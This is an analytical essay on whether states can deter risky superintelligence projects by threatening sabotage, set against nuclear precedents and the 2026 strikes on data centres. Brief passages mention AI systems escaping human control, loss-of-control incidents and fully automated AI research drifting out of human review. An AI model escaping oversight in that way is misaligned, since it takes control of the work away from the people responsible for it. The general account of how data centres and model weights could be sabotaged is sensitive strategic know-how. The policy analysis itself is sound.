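Sabotage also comes too late once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere, so destroying the data centre that trained it does not remove the danger. Barnett and Scher expect companies under light regulation to release highly capable models openly, including some that could help people make biological weapons. Threats of sabotage between states might delay the largest training projects and the release of their models. They would do less to prevent the release of a smaller model that could help a terrorist but did not threaten the balance of power.

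Many accidents would also be too minor or too local to provoke a rival. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counts two security incidents from July 2026 as recent cases of loss of control. The UK's AI Security Institute reported one. The other occurred during a model evaluation, and OpenAI dealt with it alongside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident during testing is a reason to improve containment, but hardly grounds for a foreign government to attack a data centre. Such a warning might still persuade governments to cooperate, a possibility that Barnett and Scher want researchers to study. However, a developer that feared sabotage would have a reason to conceal the incident, because admitting it could confirm a rival's suspicions.

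The argument from Compton's limit also depends on leaders knowing they are taking a serious risk. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million believes it already meets Compton's standard, so ending the race would not make it more cautious. Foreign governments could still threaten the project if they thought the danger was greater. But if both sides trusted the same safety tests and the tests were wrong, neither would see a reason to intervene. Barnett and Scher add that even if America and China credibly promised not to seek dominance over each other, both might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

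Governments may also worry too much about who will own a superintelligence and too little about whether anyone can control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats human control as a more important question than whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. It compares people who speculate about the deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A government that thinks mainly about its rival's weapons could tolerate an unsafe project at home as long as it expected to own the result.

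## Does the nuclear record support the analogy?

MAIM is named after MAD, but the sabotage it threatens is more like Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor than anything the United States and the Soviet Union did to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the stability they hope for with the Cold War standoff, and they cite past plans and attacks against nuclear programmes to show that frightened states consider sabotage. The attacks are the closer match, but they support MAIM less than the Cold War comparison seems to.

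### Retaliation and prevention

MAD works because a government that waits can still respond. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe how the United States spreads its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, keeps their locations secret, and keeps them off networks an enemy could hack. A president with ambiguous evidence of an attack can therefore, in principle, wait to find out more.

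A threat to sabotage an AI project is useful only until the project succeeds. If the state making the threat waits too long, its rival may already have a superintelligence, and perhaps the means to block any attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his account, peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He concedes that both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for a first strike, but says their senior leaders always recognised that a large one would be futile.

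Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as an additional vulnerability that nuclear powers share, not as a replacement for MAD. They also write that MAD "restrained the nuclear arms race", which is only partly true. MAD probably helped restrain the *use* of nuclear weapons, but the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. MAIM has to restrain what states build, which MAD largely failed to do.

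The original nuclear monopoly ended in 1949 because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, not because of sabotage, and the standoff developed after the weaker side had caught up. No American government ordered preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, although Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed them. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that some members of the American elite still wanted such strikes in the 1950s.

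Wildeford and Delaney make the most systematic comparison. They list seven features that make nuclear retaliation almost certain and ask whether MAIM shares them. In their judgement four are absent and three are doubtful:

| Feature | Under MAD | Under MAIM | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond | Absent |
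| Visibility | States see missiles coming in time to react | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge the danger | Absent |
| Attribution | The victim knows whom to hit | An AI attack could imitate another country's methods | Absent |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether a state could still respond after an advanced AI attack | Doubtful |
| Reliable response | Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild or move the work | Doubtful |
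| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | AI systems might escape human control | Doubtful |
| Mutual understanding | Both sides know all of this | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Absent |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD is "pedagogical" and that their argument rests on the particular features of AI. They say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state would not wait for an attack before disrupting a project it saw as an imminent threat, and that it does not depend on attribution either.

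This reply deals with part of the list. If nobody has to retaliate, it matters much less whether the victim can name its attacker or whether forces survive a first strike. The possibility that AI might escape control also partly supports MAIM, because it gives rivals another reason to intervene. But a state that threatens prevention still needs a recognisable trigger, a way to observe its rival's project and an attack that works. The attack may even have to be more reliable than nuclear retaliation, because a few warheads that get through can destroy several cities, while sabotage that damages most of an AI project may only delay it.

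On mutual understanding, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and that it has succeeded even though events have strained its assumptions about rational leaders, secure second strikes and overwhelming arsenals. A commenter who defended MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that several of the essay's points make MAD "a much more stable mutual vulnerability than MAIM".

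If the comparison with MAD is only a teaching aid, as this defence holds, then decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would be stable, and MAIM's supporters need other evidence of its stability.

### The lesson of the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues base their request not to fortify data centres on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers deliberately preserved their vulnerability to each other's missiles.

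Missile defence can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, and one also has a defence that can stop 90. That defence would be nearly useless against a full attack. But if the country with the defence struck first and destroyed 900 of the enemy's missiles, only 100 would remain to retaliate, and the defence could stop all but ten. The enemy, knowing this, would have reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

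The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty originally allowed each superpower to defend two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar formal understandings about data centres. Although they consider fortifying data centres extremely expensive, they worry that even rumours of it could alarm a rival.

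In this comparison a data centre corresponds to a city, which the treaty left exposed, rather than to a missile silo. Both superpowers hardened their silos and hid their submarines, which strengthened deterrence by protecting their ability to retaliate. The equivalent under MAIM would be to protect the means of sabotage while leaving AI projects open to attack. That separation may be hard to maintain. If a country's best cyber weapons are AI systems, they will run in data centres too, and leaving those data centres exposed would also expose the weapons.

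The ABM Treaty also required governments to give up an effective missile defence, which they could hardly have built anyway. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the later Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to intercept incoming missiles, never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy spending. A ban on fortifying data centres would be harder to sustain if fortification became practical. But the treaty held for 30 years, and Hendrycks and Khoja want the AI standoff to last only for "some years".

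### American plans against China's bomb

The closest precedents for sabotaging AI projects are attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an American plan, never carried out, to cripple China's programme in the early 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the planning from declassified documents.

The Kennedy administration wanted to stop China from getting a bomb at all. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. Kennedy's officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. They also talked to Taiwan's government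 about sabotage by commandos.

*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a study that the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared in April 1963 on how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The study's measures formed something like an escalation ladder, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities. The chiefs warned that there was "no guarantee" that open military force, or anything else, would work.

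Robert Johnson, an analyst at the State Department, examined four kinds of attack in April 1964:

- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not manage a raid alone, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help.
- The United States had no agents in China who could carry out an attack on the ground.
- A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from Taiwan could do great damage, but could not destroy a facility completely.

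Johnson thought even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in the region. He had already argued that a nuclear-armed China would behave cautiously, so he did not think the danger justified these risks.

Intelligence analysts were also wrong about which material China would use in its first bomb. In August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year, because they believed the bomb would use plutonium and that China did not yet have enough. But the plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. If saboteurs had destroyed only the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou, they would not have damaged the plant that supplied the uranium for that bomb.

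President Lyndon Johnson decided against an attack. Burr and Richelson attribute this mainly to his wish to avoid a war with China, and also to the coming election. China did not turn on its neighbours after the test, and within a decade Richard Nixon was seeking better relations. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done "far more harm than good".

A supporter of MAIM could fairly object that a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to disarm the United States, whereas a rival's superintelligence might. But officials at the time did not easily see how limited the Chinese threat was. Kennedy called it intolerable before anyone in his government had studied it systematically, and it took Robert Johnson's work to calm some of his colleagues. The Americans had about four years to debate the threat, while a government in a fast-moving AI race might have to decide on its first impression.

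The episode provides little evidence about deterrence itself. Washington mostly kept its planning secret, so nobody knows whether an explicit threat would have changed China's behaviour.

### Osirak and al Kibar

Israel's campaign against Iraq shows what can follow when a government does attack. It began with covert sabotage in April 1979, when Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulon and damaged reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed the Osirak reactor before it started operating. The raid took less than two minutes and, by Fuhrmann's count, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

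Israel wanted to prevent Iraq from making plutonium for a bomb, and the former prime minister Ehud Barak later said that the raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed the programme by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced ranged from about 1 kilogram a year, according to the CIA, to about 8, according to Israel. A bomb of the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraq may not have been able to build one.

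Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians at the site. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, workers would have needed to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. Shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that even if Iraq evaded every inspection, it would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

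Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while work on the weapon continued elsewhere.

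Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the ablest defender of the raid, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that other engineering problems would have prevented a bomb by then even without the raid. He cites an estimate that, without the war, Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

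Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a conclusion between those two views. She found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in 1979, so he and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Israel interrupted. They agree that after the raid Iraq's effort became more determined and harder to detect.

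That outcome is a problem for MAIM, which depends on projects staying visible. A government that lost a large data centre to sabotage might do as Saddam did and build its next one in secret. With current technology, it would find this harder than he did, because the largest training sites need so much power.

Israel's other peacetime strike went better. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not rebuild, and few foreign leaders complained. George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the site, because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Syria was weak, its project depended on one building, and it had no large nuclear industry with which to start again.

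### Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, which has faced nearly every rung of the escalation ladder. The best-known act of covert sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings.

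Around the end of 2009 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges it had installed at Natanz. Some American officials put the total delay at 18 months to two years, while sceptics thought it was much shorter. Iran replaced the broken machines and had about 19,000 installed by 2013. Stuxnet did not start a war, which is the advantage Hendrycks and colleagues see in cyberattacks, but it did not persuade Iran to stop either. The programme shrank only after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and expanded again after the United States withdrew in 2018.

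According to an analysis published by Georgia Tech, at least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists across nine national nuclear programmes to hold back an adversary's weapons. It lists the United States and Israel as allegedly responsible for the most attacks.

Open military strikes looked unpromising for a long time. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) gave reasons to doubt that strikes would work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites and might have secret ones too. It depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and it had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States.

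By 2025 that last condition no longer held for Israel, which had exchanged direct strikes with Iran the year before. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The declared aim was to keep Iran from getting a bomb. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

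Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. In their comparison, published that September, Hendrycks and Khoja described American pre-emption as "ongoing". The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, less than a year later.

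Iran's behaviour before 2025 still offers some support for MAIM. American and Israeli leaders had said for years that they might attack, and Iran accumulated material and expertise without assembling a weapon. Fear of an attack may have been one reason, although Iran's leaders could have had others. If it was, the threat discouraged the last step but not most of the earlier ones. A similar threat against AI might stop a government from beginning an intelligence recursion, but not from preparing everything it needed to start one quickly.

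### What the data show

Individual cases can mislead because writers remember the dramatic ones. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) therefore collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They included only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and tested statistically what made an attack more likely.

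States were more likely to attack another country's nuclear program if they felt threatened because they believed its government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They would accept serious consequences to prevent this, and neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) add that an attack typically requires a history of violent conflict between the two countries, and that countries are much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state than a democracy.

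In 2020, a team reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, according to the study's entry in FORRT's register of replications, also titled *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. This confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases or the explanation.

These findings support MAIM's claim that frightened states will act, but they are harder to reconcile with the documents on individual decisions. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and that India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. Such concerns can decide a particular case without producing a strong pattern across many. States also rarely carry out an attack outside a war. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two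 peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

### Rivals that can hit back

The biggest difference between this record and MAIM is that almost none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria could not respond to an Israeli raid by destroying Israel, and Iran's missiles did limited damage. The United States or China could destroy a country that attacked its AI projects.

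Fuhrmann's survey includes a few cases of this kind, most of which did not lead to an attack. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities during fighting on their border. It did not attack, and China kept its arsenal. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor after the raid on Osirak, but could not find a partner. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but it was already at war and the missiles missed. The survey records no case in which one nuclear power bombed another's nuclear programme.

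Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, however. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough, which is why the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A government might not risk nuclear war over one damaged data centre, and a rival could count on that. But MAIM's proponents also argue that superintelligence could decide a nation's survival. A government that believes this has a much stronger reason to sabotage its rival's project, and an equally strong reason to retaliate against sabotage of its own.

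The mutual part of the threat also has little precedent. According to Fuhrmann, every country attacked to stop it from getting the bomb was undemocratic. By that pattern, the United States is more likely to consider striking China than the reverse. The pattern may reflect which countries were able to attack as much as which governments they feared, and China's leaders may not find American democracy reassuring. Still, MAIM requires both governments to expect an attack, and the record gives China more reason to expect one than it gives the United States.

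Past attackers also had easier targets. Israel's strikes on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors succeeded because each country's programme depended on that one facility and neither country was close to a bomb. An early attack is easier to carry out but harder to justify, since the danger is still years away. A state that waited for clear evidence of an intelligence recursion could justify an attack more easily but would have much less time to carry it out.

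A delay could nevertheless be worth more in AI than it was in these cases. Robert Johnson saw little point in postponing China's bomb because China would still have one even after a five-year delay. In a close AI race, a leader that loses one year may also lose its lead, so a rival only months behind could gain a great deal from modest sabotage. The new leader would then have to expect an attack for the same reason.

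## Could sabotage stop an AI project for long enough to deter one?

Sabotage is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. The length of the delay depends on how much of the project the attacker can reach and how quickly the owner can replace what it loses. Supporters of MAIM stress how exposed the projects are, while critics point to how much an owner could replace.

### What makes the projects fragile

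The largest AI data centres can now draw about as much power as San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, estimates the power capacity of the computers at each site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November 2026 it ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at about 824.

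Hendrycks and colleagues write that nothing can currently protect a building above ground from a hypersonic missile. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would have to find a way to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and enlarging the site would be extremely hard if the project later needed ten times as many chips. A rival could also interfere during the years of construction.

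Even if concrete protected a data center from physical attack, hackers or disloyal employees could tamper with the training data, alter the model's weights, or disrupt the cooling system or the software that handles faulty chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think an intelligence service could spy on most AI companies using only an undiscovered flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. Sabotage could also be mistaken for bad luck, because training involves some randomness.

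The chip supply is another weakness, because a shortage of one component can hold back a whole country. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give it roughly a hundred times Huawei's output.

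Blocking a rival's supply of chips works slowly, however. It stops the rival from expanding but doesn't switch off the chips it already has. It would do the most damage after an attack on a data centre, when the rival needed replacements.

### Why an attack might only cause a delay

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. MIRI points out that they also track its performance closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good copy. If saboteurs spoiled a training run for two weeks before anyone noticed, the developer would lose those two weeks and the time it took to find the fault, but not the earlier months of work. Subtler tampering could do more harm, because every copy saved since it began would contain the damage. A saboteur must therefore choose between a large effect that engineers soon notice and a small one that may not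 matter.

Malware that destroys the chips themselves would avoid this problem, but it would have to reach most of them. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A country's AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies. An operator that saw machines failing could also turn off the power before the attack spread further.

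Missiles have a similar problem. According to Mazarr, neither America nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit that many to cripple the other country's whole AI industry, but might need to hit far fewer to interrupt an intelligence recursion if only the largest sites had enough chips to run one.

Destroying only New Carlisle, the largest site, would achieve little, because the United States would still have Colossus 2, which has 91 per cent as much power. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site half as large as today's biggest would have held the record seven months ago. Destroying every site more than half the size of the biggest would therefore set the record back by about seven months,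 and destroying every site more than a quarter of its size would set it back by about 14. This is only a rough guide to the damage. The true delay could be shorter, because developers would keep everything they had learned since then, or longer, because they would need time to move their work and might struggle to replace so many chips at once.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could spread the work across many smaller sites. Even if states can cripple any large project today, as Adam Khoja argues, the damage may be temporary.

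Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, and so stay competitive. Khoja answered that theft is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft doesn't slow the project down, and it makes later sabotage less useful for preventing loss of control, because the model would then exist in two countries. The thief would also need enough chips to make full use of the model, for example to run a recursion with 100,000 artificial researchers.

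MIRI's essay offers a little evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. Neither hacking nor even missile strikes halted AI development in any of the games the essay draws on, though it calls this a limited sample. The outcomes of such games also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

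### Data centres in the 2026 war on Iran

Real evidence came in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Another drone landed near a third data centre in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies the reliability of data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

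AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with several "availability zones" that can take over from one another. The attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones. The usual backup arrangements failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once, according to Christian (2026) in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*.

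The expected recovery time kept growing. At the end of April, AWS said restoring its operations would take several months, in a statement quoted by Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones and replacing the damaged equipment, but gave no date for restoring service. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

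AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, as Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports. A few drones had closed data centres for at least half a year, but had disrupted customers' work much less.

Moving would be harder for an AI developer than it was for most of those customers. A bank's website can run on a small share of the machines in almost any data centre, but a large training run needs a huge number of connected chips, and few clusters of that size sit idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. But a government that believed its survival was at stake could order another company to give up its data centre. The United States has at least two other sites about as large as Colossus 2.

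The attacks also took place in an open war, close to Iran, against ordinary cloud services. A government that wanted to close a site in Tennessee in peacetime would have to reach much further, and probably could not bomb it again during repairs. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, but weaker evidence of how long a frontier AI project would stop.

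The attacks may also have changed how developers protect themselves. AWS's permanent loss of data gives developers a reason to keep copies of a model's weights in several places, although each extra copy is another target for thieves. The Emirates began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Supporters of MAIM want states to avoid this kind of fortification, but an actual attack makes it more attractive.

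### How effective does sabotage have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the delay matters. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100, and its project costs 5 and has a 40 per cent chance of success. The expected gain is 40 minus 5, or 35, so the project is worthwhile.

Now suppose a rival threatens sabotage that would remove a share *e* of the project's chance of success. The expected gain falls to

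40 × (1 − *e*) − 5.

| Share of the chance removed | Remaining chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35 |
| 50% | 20% | 15 |
| 75% | 10% | 5 |
| 87.5% | 5% | 0 |
| 95% | 2% | −3 |

Sabotage that halves the chance of success still leaves an expected gain of 15, so the government goes ahead. Denial alone deters the government only if sabotage is more than 87.5 per cent effective. The threshold was 95 per cent in the earlier example because that project was certain to succeed if nobody interfered. A project that is likely to fail anyway is easier to deter, so the threat weakens as a rival gets closer to success.

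Effectiveness here means how much sabotage reduces the leader's chance of finishing first, not the share of chips it destroys. A six-month delay could remove most of that chance if the leader's competitor is three months behind, but hardly any of it if the competitor is two years behind.

The threshold also rises with the stakes. If the government values winning at 1,000 instead of 100, sabotage has to be more than 98.75 per cent effective to deter it. MAIM's supporters argue that a state's survival is at stake, and the stronger their case is, the more reliable sabotage has to be.

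In some cases, only part of a project's cost would count. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, which it expects to rent to customers. If the data centres already exist and pay for themselves, a government might need to spend only 1 more, in the units of the original example, to attempt a recursion. Sabotage would then have to be more than 97.5 per cent effective to deter the attempt.

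A state that can't make its sabotage this reliable must also threaten something else. With sabotage that is 50 per cent effective, the expected punishment in the original example must exceed 15. If the government thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that its rival would carry out the punishment, the threatened harm must exceed 60, more than half the value of superintelligence. Once sabotage has done what it can, breaking more computers can't add much to the threat, so the extra harm would have to fall on things outside the project.

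This is why MIRI expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment. It doubts that delay alone would deter a state that hoped for world dominance or feared destruction, and thinks a strong enough threat would have to include attacks on non-AI assets or even general hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve such threats for the top of their escalation ladder, but judging by the arithmetic, governments might need them much sooner.

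### Would stopping be any better than being sabotaged?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) makes the RAND objection that stopping leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged. In the illustration, a government that gives up gets nothing, and one whose project is completely sabotaged loses 5, the cost of the project. The threat of sabotage therefore can't make trying much worse than stopping.

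Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that delay, the cost of protection and the signal a state sends by fortifying its project still matter. To test the cost of protection with the same numbers, suppose a government spends another 10 on fortifying its project, which reduces the effectiveness of sabotage from 50 to 25 per cent. The chance of success rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but the total cost rises from 5 to 15, so the expected gain is still 15. The government has tripled its spending and is no better off on average, which is the kind of burden Hendrycks and Khoja mean. It would be better off if the same protection cost less than 10. Spare data centres that serve paying customers until an emergency might be cheap enough. Mazarr recommends dispersing and duplicating AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make the American AI industry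 more resilient so that conflict would not disrupt its progress.

Delaying a project has value even when deterrence fails. A six-month setback might give governments time to negotiate or researchers time to find a dangerous fault in a model. But to cause that delay, someone has to carry out the attack and accept the risk of a wider conflict, which the threat of sabotage was supposed to avoid.

Leaders may also be more cautious than a calculation of average gains implies, since MIRI points out that states are often averse to risk. In the illustration, sabotage that is 50 per cent effective leaves the project with an 80 per cent chance of failure. A government might refuse those odds even though the average outcome is positive, especially if failure meant losing a very large public investment.

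Fear of losing to a rival can push a government to continue its project despite the threat of sabotage. The illustration assumes that a government loses nothing by giving up, which is roughly true only if its rival gives up as well. If a government expected to lose 20 by stopping, because its rival would go on to win, it would be much better off continuing a project with an expected gain of 0. Sabotage therefore has to restrain both sides, or each will have a reason to continue for fear that the other will win.

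### What if one side has much more to attack?

The two sides' projects are currently very unequal. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) ranks as the largest in the world by computing capacity, though not by power. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, 18 per cent as much as Colossus 2, so its chips do less computing per unit of electricity. Epoch AI expects Horinger's capacity to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

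This comparison covers only two sites, and China could have many more of moderate size. But Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that the gap between the two countries is also large.

America has more to lose from an exchange of attacks on data centres, but it also has more sites to which it could move work. If China disabled Colossus 2, American developers could try to move to New Carlisle or Abilene. China would have fewer alternatives to Horinger, and Huawei would struggle to supply the chips for a replacement. Small sites are easier to protect in some ways, because they attract less attention and, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, are easier to cool underground than the largest supercomputers.

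The inequality also affects who is deterred. Suppose that China's project has only a 10 per cent chance of success and everything else in the illustration stays the same. Its expected gain without sabotage is 5, so sabotage that is more than 50 per cent effective is enough to deter it. Deterring the American project, which has a 40 per cent chance of success, still takes sabotage that is more than 87.5 per cent effective. Sabotage that was 60 per cent effective on both sides would therefore deter China but not America, even though America's project, as the leader, is more likely to produce the monopoly that MAIM is meant to prevent.

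Agreements to stay vulnerable would also be unequal. The United States would leave much larger and more advanced projects exposed in return for being able to sabotage Chinese projects that worried it less. It might reasonably decide that protecting its own data centres mattered more than being able to sabotage China's. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easier to agree on because each superpower had cities that the other could destroy.

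China can threaten American data centres if it has hackers or missiles that can reach them, even if its own data centres are smaller and it is losing the AI race. But if it can't disable enough American sites, and America can do proportionally more damage in return, China would have little to gain from a contest confined to data centres. To compensate, it would have to threaten something America could not replace as easily, such as its power grid or satellites.

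## What would count as crossing the line, and could a rival see it?

In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks has proposed thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as the trigger for sabotage. He expects this recursive process to take months, and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it in that time.

This red line concerns how AI is used rather than what it is able to do. A company could own a model good enough to do research by itself without crossing the line, as long as people kept directing the work. Hendrycks and colleagues single out fully automated research because of its speed. Even if it made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

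### Approaching the line

MIRI considers the start of a recursion the latest point at which anyone could react, because a company whose model can already do research unaided needs no new building or equipment to begin one. It could move its AI agents from working on customers' software to designing their successors within a day. MIRI calls the gap between acceptable use and a decisive advantage the "breakout" distance, and doubts that any government could watch closely enough, or respond fast enough, when the gap is this short.

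A company can also approach the line in steps too small to fight over, none of which looks like a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing. MIRI uses the same term and compares it to the gradual pressure that states put on Ukraine and Taiwan. For example, the AI might fix bugs one month and design experiments a few months later, and later still a manager might stop reading the results before approving the next round.

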